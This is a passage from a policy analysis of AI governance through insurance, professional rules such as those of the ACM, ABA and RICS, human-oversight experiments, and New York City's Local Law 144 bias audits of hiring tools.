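There is little public evidence of uptake. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says its certification allowed "leading insurers" to offer it AI-specific cover for the first time, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Schellman, BSI and Sensiba offer audits, so they at least expect demand. Certified companies don't have to buy the insurance, so the number of certificates would not show how many companies an insurer had influenced. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the losses caused by certified agents and by similar uncertified ones.

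Large insurers may follow. Evan Greenberg, the head of Chubb, expects a mix of exclusions and separate AI policies, and can imagine certification standards that help insurers judge a customer's risk (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*).

### When a premium rewards safety

An insurer can make a safeguard pay for itself by lowering the premium. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of facing a $2 million claim over its AI system, and testing every update before release would cut that chance to 2% at a cost of $40,000 a year. Expected insured losses would fall from $100,000 to $40,000 a year. If the insurer lowers the premium by the full $60,000 difference, the company comes out $20,000 a year ahead after paying for the tests.

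The insurer has to pass on more than two thirds of the saving for this to work. With a discount of $30,000, the company would lose $10,000 a year by testing. The insurer must also be able to confirm that the company does the tests, or careless companies will claim the discount too.

Now suppose the company also uses a hiring tool that unfairly rejects 100 applicants a year, each of whom loses $3,000 in earnings. Another $40,000 safeguard would prevent the whole $300,000 loss. But the applicants don't know that software rejected them, so nobody sues and the insurer pays nothing. The safeguard wouldn't reduce insured losses, so the premium would stay the same. A company that looks only at its premium will therefore buy the first safeguard but not this one.

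An insurer's price reflects only the part of a principle that can lead to an insured claim. The law can widen that part. For example, if applicants had a right to know that software had assessed them, more of them would sue, and the insurer would have a reason to ask about bias.

### Are insurers good regulators?

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, makes the optimistic case for insurers as regulators. An insurer sees losses across thousands of customers and loses its own money if it misjudges their risk. If it charges careful customers too much, a competitor can win them over. Government regulators rarely have such detailed data or such strong incentives to use it.

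Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). An insurer can often make money by pricing a risk or excluding it, without reducing it. Inspecting a customer and improving its safety costs money, and the customer may switch the following year to another insurer, which then gets the benefit.

Cyber insurance offers evidence both for and against the idea that insurers can get companies to improve their security. In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore found that insurance had only a weak influence on security, partly because discounts gave companies little reason to invest in it. Then ransomware, which locks victims' data until they pay, caused heavy losses. Many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity as well as a password.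 This gave companies that wanted affordable cover a strong reason to install it.

A 2022 lawsuit shows that a policyholder can lose its cover for falsely claiming to meet such a requirement, but also that the insurer may not discover the false claim until after an attack. Travelers had sold a cyber policy to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company used it only for its firewall and asked a court to cancel the policy. The company agreed to the cancellation.

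Insurers also need to learn from past losses. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Woods, found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write detailed reports after a cyberattack, because the victim's opponents could use them in court. This deprives insurers of evidence about which safeguards work.

AI insurance today resembles early cyber insurance more than later cyber insurance. There have been few claims, as Marsh's chief executive told investors, so insurers have little data for setting prices. AI also has no safeguard as specific and widely accepted as multi-factor authentication is in cybersecurity. And one fault can affect many customers at once. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated AI inspection system passes an entire faulty production run, which leads to thousands of identical claims. Excluding AI risks is therefore cheaper for insurers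 than working out how to make customers safer, and Abraham and Schwarcz's account fits better for now. Ben-Shahar and Logue's may fit better once insurers have paid enough AI claims to learn from them.

### What an exclusion does to incentives

An exclusion doesn't really translate a principle into a requirement, because it doesn't oblige the company to do anything. Under Berkley's wording, a company loses its cover whether it tests its AI every week or never. An exclusion comes closest to omitting the principle. The company bears the risk again, and its incentives then depend on how much it can afford to lose.

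The table uses the earlier example of a $40,000 safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $2 million claim from 5% to 2%. The table's figures exclude legal costs and damage to the company's reputation.

| Situation | Company's expected saving per year | Does the safeguard pay? | Who compensates the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured, premium reflects the safeguard | $60,000 | Yes | The insurer |
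| Insured, same premium either way | $0 | No | The insurer |
| Excluded, company can pay $2 million | $60,000 | Yes | The company |
| Excluded, company has only $500,000 | $15,000 | No | The company, up to $500,000 |

For a rich company, an exclusion can be better for safety than a policy whose price ignores safeguards, because the company then pays for its own mistakes. A small company can lose no more than it has, so it has less reason to be careful, and the victim may recover only a quarter of the damages. Large companies can set up a "captive", an insurer they own, which Fenwick suggests for gaps in AI cover. A captive spreads the cost over time but leaves the risk with the company.

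Exclusions can also discourage record-keeping. If an insurer pays for a loss only when AI played no part in it, a company has a reason not to record where it used AI, even though under the OECD principles decisions should be traceable. Insuraviews expects some insurers to restore cover for AI use that a company discloses and an outsider can audit. Under such a policy, a company that failed to keep records would lose its cover.

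## Professional rules, and experiments on whether they change decisions

Professional bodies put pressure on individuals, such as the lawyer who signs a brief or the surveyor who values a house, while government buyers and insurers put pressure on organisations. A professional body's power depends mainly on whether people need its approval to work.

### Why some bodies can end a career

American lawyers need a state licence to practise, and the state's highest court can take it away. Software developers generally don't need a licence, so a developer expelled from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, can keep working.

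The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a British body with members worldwide, is in between. Anyone in Britain may work as a surveyor, but only RICS members may call themselves chartered surveyors. Mortgage lenders usually want valuations from members, so an expelled valuer loses much of the market.

The American Bar Association (ABA) is also a voluntary association and cannot disbar anyone. It publishes model rules of conduct and opinions on what the rules mean. The model rules bind lawyers only once a state adopts them. Nearly every state has rules based on the ABA's, so state authorities take its opinions seriously.

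| | ACM code of ethics (2018) | ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024) | RICS standard on AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | All computing professionals | Lawyers who use generative AI | RICS members and the firms it regulates |
| Typical duty | Disclose a system's limitations | Check the output as far as the task requires | Decide in writing whether an output is reliable |
| Who enforces it | ACM, against its members | State courts and bar authorities, under state rules | RICS |
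| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion | Loss of the licence | Expulsion and loss of the title |
| Discipline over AI | No public record comparable to the lawyers' | Fines and suspensions | In force only since March 2026 |

### What the three texts require

ACM (2018) addresses its code to everyone who works in computing, including students, and to anyone who uses the technology "in an impactful way". *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* explains that professionals should disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties, and be honest about their own qualifications. They should also take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. But ACM handles complaints only about members of the association and its special interest groups, so someone who loses a benefit because of badly tested software can't use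 the procedure against a developer who belongs to neither.

Opinion 512 applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. A lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do. Before entering a client's information into a tool that learns from its inputs, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a standard sentence in the contract is not enough. Lawyers must correct false citations they have given a court. They may bill only for the hours they worked, even if the job would have taken longer without AI.

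How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool by comparing its summaries of a small set of contracts with the originals may not need to read every contract in a larger set. This is sensible, since a tool saves little time if someone has to check all its work. But the opinion doesn't specify how many contracts to test the tool on or how many errors are too many.

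The RICS standard is the most detailed of the three. Pullinger and Rowlands (2025), in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, set out duties that apply when AI has a "material impact" on a surveying service:

- The firm records why AI is the best tool for the job and keeps a register of the systems it uses.
- It asks suppliers in writing about matters such as gaps in the training data and the supplier's liability.
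- It keeps a register of risks, including bias, and reviews it at least every quarter.
- It tells clients in writing, before using AI, when and why it will do so.
- A named surveyor accepts responsibility for each written decision on whether an output is reliable.

Firms must also tell clients how to contest the use of AI and seek redress, a part of the OECD principles that ISO/IEC 42001 largely leaves out. Only clients have these rights under the standard. If a bank refuses a mortgage because of a valuation it commissioned, the house buyer gets no notice under the standard, because the surveyor's client is the bank.

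RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary proceedings and expects judges to do the same. The law firm CMS points out in *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026) that the new duties also matter to the insurers that cover surveyors' mistakes. RICS deliberately left technical detail out of the standard because AI changes so quickly, according to Ward's *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* (2026). As a result, nearly all the duties are about records, and a firm can fully comply with them while using an inaccurate model.

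The rule on high-volume work illustrates the problem. A firm that automates valuations does not have to examine each one but must check random samples at regular intervals. If 2% of the valuations are badly wrong, a sample of 10 has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, a sample of 50 a 64% chance, and a sample of 150 a 95% chance. The standard does not set a sample size, so all three would satisfy its wording. Even the largest sample is useful only if the surveyor notices that a valuation is wrong.

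### IEEE 7010: turning wellbeing into indicators

Like ACM, the engineering association IEEE has a code of ethics that it can enforce against its members. It also publishes technical standards that anyone can use, so engineers can influence companies that employ no IEEE members.

IEEE 7010, published in 2020, deals with a value that the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU AI Act omit. It is a "recommended practice" for assessing how AI affects human wellbeing. The method has five activities:

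1. The developer works out who uses the system and who else it affects, and consults them.
2. It chooses indicators of wellbeing from twelve domains: life satisfaction, feelings, psychological wellbeing, community, culture, education, economy, environment, government, health, human settlements and work.
3. It plans how to collect the data and collects them.
4. It analyses the data and uses the results to improve the system.
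5. It repeats the process as the system and its users change.

A company introducing an app that assigns shifts to delivery drivers could measure "wellbeing" by asking drivers how satisfied they are with life on a scale from 0 to 10, how many hours they sleep, and how often they see friends. It would ask before introducing the app and again six months later. If drivers sleep an hour less, the company has learned something that a test of the app's accuracy would not have shown.

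Average life satisfaction can still hide harm to some drivers. It could stay at 7 even if a tenth of them fell from 7 to 4, as long as the rest rose slightly. A change can also have another cause, such as higher rents, so the company would need a comparison group of drivers without the app. IEEE 7010 is only a recommendation and sets no minimum level of wellbeing, so a company can measure a decline and keep the app as it is.

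### What lawyers have been punished for

Most of the public evidence on professional discipline over AI concerns lawyers. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who keeps a database of legal decisions about fake citations and other content that AI made up. In mid-January 2026 it had 806 cases, according to a Daily Journal count. Of these, 430 involved people representing themselves and 312 involved lawyers. Courts had imposed at least 186 monetary sanctions and referred 70 cases to regulators such as state bars.

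*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November the database had more than 2,000 decisions, most of which still involved people without a lawyer. These people have no licence to lose, so a professional duty to check AI output does not apply to them. The increase does not prove that sanctions fail to deter lawyers, because AI use has grown too. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Measuring deterrence would require checking a random sample of filings, including those that nobody challenged.

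Fines vary widely. The software vendor Vaquill lists 19 American matters with amounts from $2,000 to about $110,000, the largest of which includes legal fees. A few lawyers have also lost the right to practise for a time:

- California's bar court ordered a one-year suspension, stayed after 30 days, over a single filing, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*.
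- Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor for six months, but only from appearing before that court, over filings in a murder case, as ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports.
- A tribunal in Ontario suspended a lawyer for six months. Three of the four cases in her filing did not exist, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’* (2026).
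- A federal appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months over a brief with invented material. In the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026), immigration authorities then suspended him for the same length of time.
- Ohio's Supreme Court suspended a lawyer indefinitely in November 2026.

An Ohio lawyer was suspended after she cited four cases that did not exist. When the judge asked for copies, the lawyer sent 1,395 pages of other cases, and she did not admit to using AI until a hearing. But Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) also describes neglected clients and a $625,000 malpractice judgment, so the suspension doesn't show what penalty a lawyer would face for fake citations alone.

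Dishonesty matters in most of these cases. The lawyers in Ontario and before the federal appeals court had made false statements about their use of AI, and the California court found the lawyer in its case "not forthcoming". By contrast, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Lawyers can also be disciplined for carelessness, as when another California lawyer accepted discipline in February 2026 for recklessly failing to work competently (Konnath, 2026, *Calif. Atty Agrees To Discipline From State Bar Over AI Errors*).

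Courts punish fake citations partly because anyone with a legal database can show within minutes that a case does not exist. Hicks warns that AI also produces arguments that hurt the client in less obvious ways. A lawyer who relies on an AI summary that leaves out the best defence breaks the same duty of competence, but the client may never find out. In practice, enforcement therefore covers only errors that an opponent or judge can spot.

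### Does reading a code change decisions?

ACM intends its code to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code changes such decisions with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States (*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, 2018).

The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of the code with access to the full text. All participants then responded to 11 dilemmas, most of them based on questions that developers had posted online. In one, the developer could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. For each dilemma,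 participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any of the 11 dilemmas. It also made no difference when the researchers counted only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the company's page.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, though. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 50% of those who didn't. With so few participants and so many dilemmas, a gap of 21 points could be due to chance. In the dilemma about the hard drive, 32 of the 34 students who had not seen the code already chose to stay late, which left little room for the code to increase that share.

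McNamara and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured intentions. Developers answering a questionnaire don't risk losing a promotion by refusing an order, as they might at work. Both groups' answers were therefore probably more ethical than their decisions at work would be, but it is hard to predict how this affects the difference between the groups. Six earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two found no effect.

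The experiment also compared a specific code with a general appeal to ethics, so a company that now has neither might still gain something from adopting one. No one in the experiment could be punished for ignoring the code, so the result doesn't show whether developers would behave differently if, like lawyers, they could lose a licence. In an interview with NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill still called keeping the code up to date "an admirable thing", but asked what else the profession could do.

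One answer may be to teach developers about past scandals. A dilemma in the study resembled the Volkswagen affair, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly during official tests. Nineteen students mentioned the affair afterwards, and none of them would have written such software. Of the other 44 students, 12 would have. Only one of the professionals mentioned the affair, and 42 of 105 were willing to write the software. Knowledge of the affair was not randomly assigned, so the difference among students may arise because those who follow such news care more about ethics. A proper trial would give a randomly chosen group of developers a short account of a scandal before they faced the dilemmas.

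### Can a person catch the machine's mistakes?

Opinion 512, the RICS standard and the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement all rely on a competent person to check what AI produces. These checks work only if people notice bad recommendations and don't override good ones.

The Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, built the experiment in three stages:

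1. They asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for doing a job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back.
2. They trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored both characteristics.
3. They showed each professional 12 pairs of applicants. Some professionals chose alone, some with advice from the fair AI and some with advice from the generic AI. They earned more if the applicant they picked did well.

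The professionals saw how each characteristic had affected the AI's grade. The researchers also told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. These conditions should have made oversight easier than it is in most offices.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when the AI clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They slightly favoured women without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. Even with the fair AI, Germans still preferred German applicants and Italians still preferred Italian ones.

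The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) summarised this as the overseers having "largely ignored" the AI, which is true of individual choices but misleading about the total. Suppose professionals choose between a man and an equally good woman 1,000 times, and pick the woman 520 times when they decide alone. If an AI that always recommends the man changes one decision in 20, they pick the woman 470 times. The group now favours men, even though each professional often overrides the AI and feels independent.

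The study is limited because the professionals saw only what the AI saw, whereas a real recruiter can also phone a former employer. In interviews, participants said they contributed most by judging a person's particular situation, which the experiment gave them no chance to do. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

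In other experiments, people deferred more to AI. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson and colleagues, examined how simulated AI that favoured particular racial groups affected 528 people screening job applicants. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose applicants of all groups at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one group, they chose its candidates up to 90% of the time. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. Taking the test helped somewhat but did not make people reliable overseers.

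In the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments on advice to public officials and found no general tendency to defer to algorithms. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The researchers did not find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants they tested soon after a scandal over discriminatory software for childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. That fits the result on Volkswagen, but the researchers did not control who knew about the scandal in either study.

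### When checking makes results worse

A person checking an answer can fail by accepting a wrong one or rejecting a right one. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured both errors in a study of 27 radiologists who graded mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from AI, and the researchers had made some of these grades wrong on purpose.

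The last column of the table is calculated from the study's figures. It gives the accuracy above which the software would do better alone than with the radiologists' review, if they kept reacting to its suggestions in the same way.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Review helps if the software's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% | about 50% |
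| Moderate | 81% | 25% | about 57% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% | about 72% |

For example, suppose the software grades 90 of 100 mammograms correctly. A very experienced radiologist would keep about 74 of the 90 correct grades and fix about five of the ten wrong ones, leaving 79 correct. On this measure, the review would make the result worse, although it would catch nearly half of the software's errors.

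The calculation shows why a count of corrected errors is not enough to prove that oversight works, but it does not justify removing the doctor. Radiologists would probably learn to trust software that is right 90% of the time, and a grade that differs by one step may not change the treatment. One dangerous error that a doctor catches can also matter more than several harmless changes in the other direction.

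In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors trained to use AI still scored lower when a language model gave them wrong advice. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with the model's help. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received only correct advice scored about 85%, while those who received wrong advice in three of the six cases scored about 73%. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

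Changing the order of work seems more promising. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interfaces that make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking them to decide for themselves before they see the AI's suggestion. Among 199 participants, these interfaces reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But participants liked them least, so a busy firm may be tempted to switch them off.

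### What a duty to review should include

Checking AI output works best when the person can compare it with something reliable. A lawyer can look up a citation, but a recruiter who sees one recommendation at a time cannot tell whether the software rejects too many women, because the bias appears only across hundreds of decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing TechDispatch (2025) lists mistaken assumptions about overseers, such as that they know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions.

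A rule that only requires review therefore replaces a result with a procedure. It can also change whom the principle protects. If a surveyor signs for an output whose errors she could not realistically have noticed, the client is no safer, but the firm and its software supplier can blame her.

A serious objection to drawing this conclusion from experiments is that the participants risked a few euros or nothing, while a surveyor or lawyer risks a career, and people check more carefully when their name is on the document. The extra care probably helps them catch mistakes that care alone can reveal. Yet lawyers who could lose their licences have repeatedly failed to look up citations, which is one of the easiest checks to make. A stronger incentive also doesn't enable a recruiter to see, in a single case, a pattern that appears only across many.

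A professional body could require firms to test how well their staff review AI recommendations. A bank might mix 100 loan recommendations that it knows to be wrong, and 100 that it knows to be right, into its staff's normal work. It would record how many of each the staff change, compare their results with those of the software alone, and remove the test cases before any customer is affected. The bank would then know whether its staff catch 20 or 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations, and the professional body could set a minimum for that figure. In a related proposal, Gaudeul and colleagues suggest monitoring final outcomes for bias and examining the overrides as well as the AI.

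## Field audits: a bias-audit law in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The audits check for bias that a recruiter could not see in a single case.

The law measures fairness as a ratio, which employers must publish on their websites. Two research teams and a state auditor have reviewed the published results. They had the most difficulty interpreting the many websites with no results.

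### From the first bill to the city's rule

The first bill, from 2020, targeted companies that sell hiring software. According to JD Supra's *NYC Employers*, a seller would have needed a bias audit from the past year and would have had to offer the buyer a free audit every year. The audit would have assessed whether the tool was likely to comply with the city's anti-discrimination law, which covers age, disability, religion and many other characteristics as well as race and gender.

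In November 2021 the New York City Council passed a narrower bill, *Local Law 144* (2021). The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then defined the main terms in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

| | First bill (2020) | Statute (2021) | Department's rule (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs the audit | Sellers of the software | Employers and employment agencies that use it | As in the statute |
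| Which tools | Statistical systems that filter candidates automatically | Tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | Only tools whose output counts alone, counts most or overrules other factors |
| Which groups | All those in the city's anti-discrimination law | Race, ethnicity and sex | Also combinations of these, but auditors may leave out groups below 2% of the data |
| Which measure | Likely compliance with that law | "Disparate impact", with no formula | The impact ratio |
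| Pass mark | None | None | None |

Some of this narrowing had practical reasons. A city can regulate local employers but not software companies elsewhere. Employers generally don't collect data on applicants' religion or disabilities, partly because other laws restrict it, so an auditor could hardly test for bias on those grounds.

Campaigners had asked the City Council for a stronger law. In the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), twelve organisations complained that the bill had no penalty for using a tool that an audit found to be biased. They also wanted applicants to be able to sue under the new law. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), twenty organisations asked the Council to protect disabled people. The Council adopted none of these proposals, though applicants can still sue under older laws.

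Under the department's definition, whether a tool is covered depends largely on how the employer uses it. Suppose two employers use the same software to score CVs. The first weights the score at 40% and experience and an interview at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the score and the interview at 40% each and experience at 20%. Because the score doesn't count more than every other factor, the second employer needs no audit unless it also uses the score to overrule other conclusions.

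The rule also weakened candidates' right to avoid the software. The statute lets them request another selection process, but the rule doesn't require the employer to provide one.

Some of the department's changes made the law stricter. The department barred auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the software company. It also dropped a technical condition that would have excluded some tools from the law, as Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* explains.

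### How the impact ratio works

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software selects 120 men and 66 women for interviews.

1. The selection rate is the share of a group that the software selects: 120 of 400 men, or 30%, and 66 of 300 women, or 22%.
2. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For women it is 22 divided by 30, or 0.73. For men it is 1.

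Many employers compare this ratio with 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule". The rule comes from 1978 guidelines on employee selection, in which US federal agencies said they would generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the software would have had to select 72 women to reach 0.8, six more than it did. The threshold is only a rule of thumb. The agencies have also used tests of statistical significance, and courts have refused to adopt a single number.

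Local Law 144 does not mention the four-fifths rule. The employer has to publish the 0.73 impact ratio and can then keep using the software. In the department's own example of an audit, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The department attaches no consequence to that ratio. The law narrows the duty to be fair and replaces it with a procedure in which employers measure and disclose impact ratios.

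The ratio is also unstable in small groups. If software selects 12 of 40 men and 7 of 30 women, the ratio is 0.78, but selecting two more women would bring it to 1. This is a good reason to let auditors leave out very small groups, though those groups are often Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. As a result, the law produces the least information about some of the people most at risk.

### What the ratio cannot detect

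Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the published ratio is still 1 even though women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

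The ratio misses other problems too:

- Uselessness. A tool that picks applicants at random will have a ratio close to 1 if enough people apply. The computer scientist Stoyanovich (2020), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, recommended that audits also show whether a tool works better than a coin flip and whether the features it uses are relevant to the job.
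- Later decisions. The software may rank men and women equally while the managers who interview them prefer men.
- The reasons for a gap. A tool may penalise something related to race, such as the languages a person speaks. But a gap can also have a legitimate cause, for instance if the job requires a licence that fewer people in one group hold.
- Other kinds of discrimination. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

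Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, raise the points about later decisions and hidden substitutes for race. They sell more extensive audits, so they have an interest in finding the required audit inadequate, but both points follow from the formula.

The ratio is useful because it is easy to calculate and doesn't require an auditor to know who would have done the job well. Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so better measures of accuracy are often impossible. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate a tool, although a high one is weak evidence that the tool is fair.

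### Searching 391 employers' websites

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

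Only 18 employers had published an audit, and 13 had published a notice to candidates. Of the 267 with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The students often gave up after clicking through more than 15 pages.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not reflect shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

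These numbers don't show that most employers broke the law, because an outsider can't always tell whether a missing report is a breach. Wright and colleagues call such cases "null compliance". The table is based on their list of possible reasons for a missing report.

| Why there is no report | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses a tool and rightly considers it outside the law | No |
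| It uses a covered tool and wrongly considers it outside the law | Yes |
| It uses a covered tool and has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It is waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but withholds the result | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It has published the audit where few people would look | Possibly, because the summary must be easy to find |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right, but nobody outside a company can check how much weight it gives to a score. Employers can therefore decide what the law means without a court agreeing first, as Edelman's theory would predict.

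An employer with a bad result may also save money by not publishing it. The fine for a repeated breach is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the study began, one employer had removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It didn't explain why, and it may have stopped using the tool.

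### What 116 audits contain

Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities then examined the audits themselves in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues). They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool for one position. They put the figures into a single dataset and checked every entry against the original report.

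Gerchick's team found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The two results are hard to compare directly because Wright's team counted individual ratios, while Gerchick's counted audits with at least one low ratio. A full audit like the department's example contains 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations, so even a small share of low ratios can leave many audits with at least one. Gerchick's sample was also larger and more recent.

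All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, so an audit of sex alone would have missed them.

Abbott and colleagues' model suggests that adverse findings should be rare when an organisation chooses and pays its own auditor. The 53% figure is evidence against that, perhaps because a fixed formula leaves auditors little room to be lenient. They have more discretion over which data to use and how to describe the result. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which a tool had failed those standards.

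In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, sometimes for most of them. In the earlier example, suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women whom the software rejected, the selection rate for women falls from 22% to 16.5% and the ratio from 0.73 to 0.55. If they were all women whom it selected, the rate rises to 41.5%, well above the men's.

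Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit with the necessary figures. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, but this unrealistically assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. If those applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure is 28%. The difference shows how much the published ratios depend on applicants who didn't give their race or sex, but neither figure measures how many tools discriminate.

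An employer with too little data of its own can also use other data:

- Pooled data come from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that has already used the tool must add its own data to the pool, but readers can't tell how much of the result depends on them. A tool could have a ratio of 0.95 across ten employers and 0.6 at one.
- Test data come from somewhere other than real use of the tool. About 16% of the reports relied on them. In one case, the auditor gave invented applicants random scores, which should produce ratios near 1 whatever the real software does.

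Some reports from different employers contained identical results for what seemed to be the same tools. One auditor, DCI Consulting Group, produced all of these reports, and data pooled across employers may explain the matching results. But an applicant to one of these employers would probably assume the figures described that employer's own hiring.

Even the arithmetic varied, and 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible under the department's formula. The researchers couldn't find the date when the employer started using the tool in 86% of the audits, although the law requires employers to publish it. They could match only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 with one from the following year, although employers need a new audit every year to keep using a tool.

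### One breach or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined how well the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies published the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells bias audits and so benefits when employers fear enforcement.

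The department has not confirmed the 17 potential breaches, and one company could account for several. But the gap between one and 17 suggests that the department's review was superficial. DLA Piper reports that staff had a workbook for such reviews but didn't use it, and didn't consult the city's technology office.

The department had taken the 32 companies from lists by Cornell and the ACLU, so all of them had published something. The Comptroller's comparison therefore shows how well the department checked such employers, but not how many others used a covered tool without publishing anything.

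The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. It received two complaints in two years, according to a software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would help, but applicants who don't know that software scored their applications have no reason to call.

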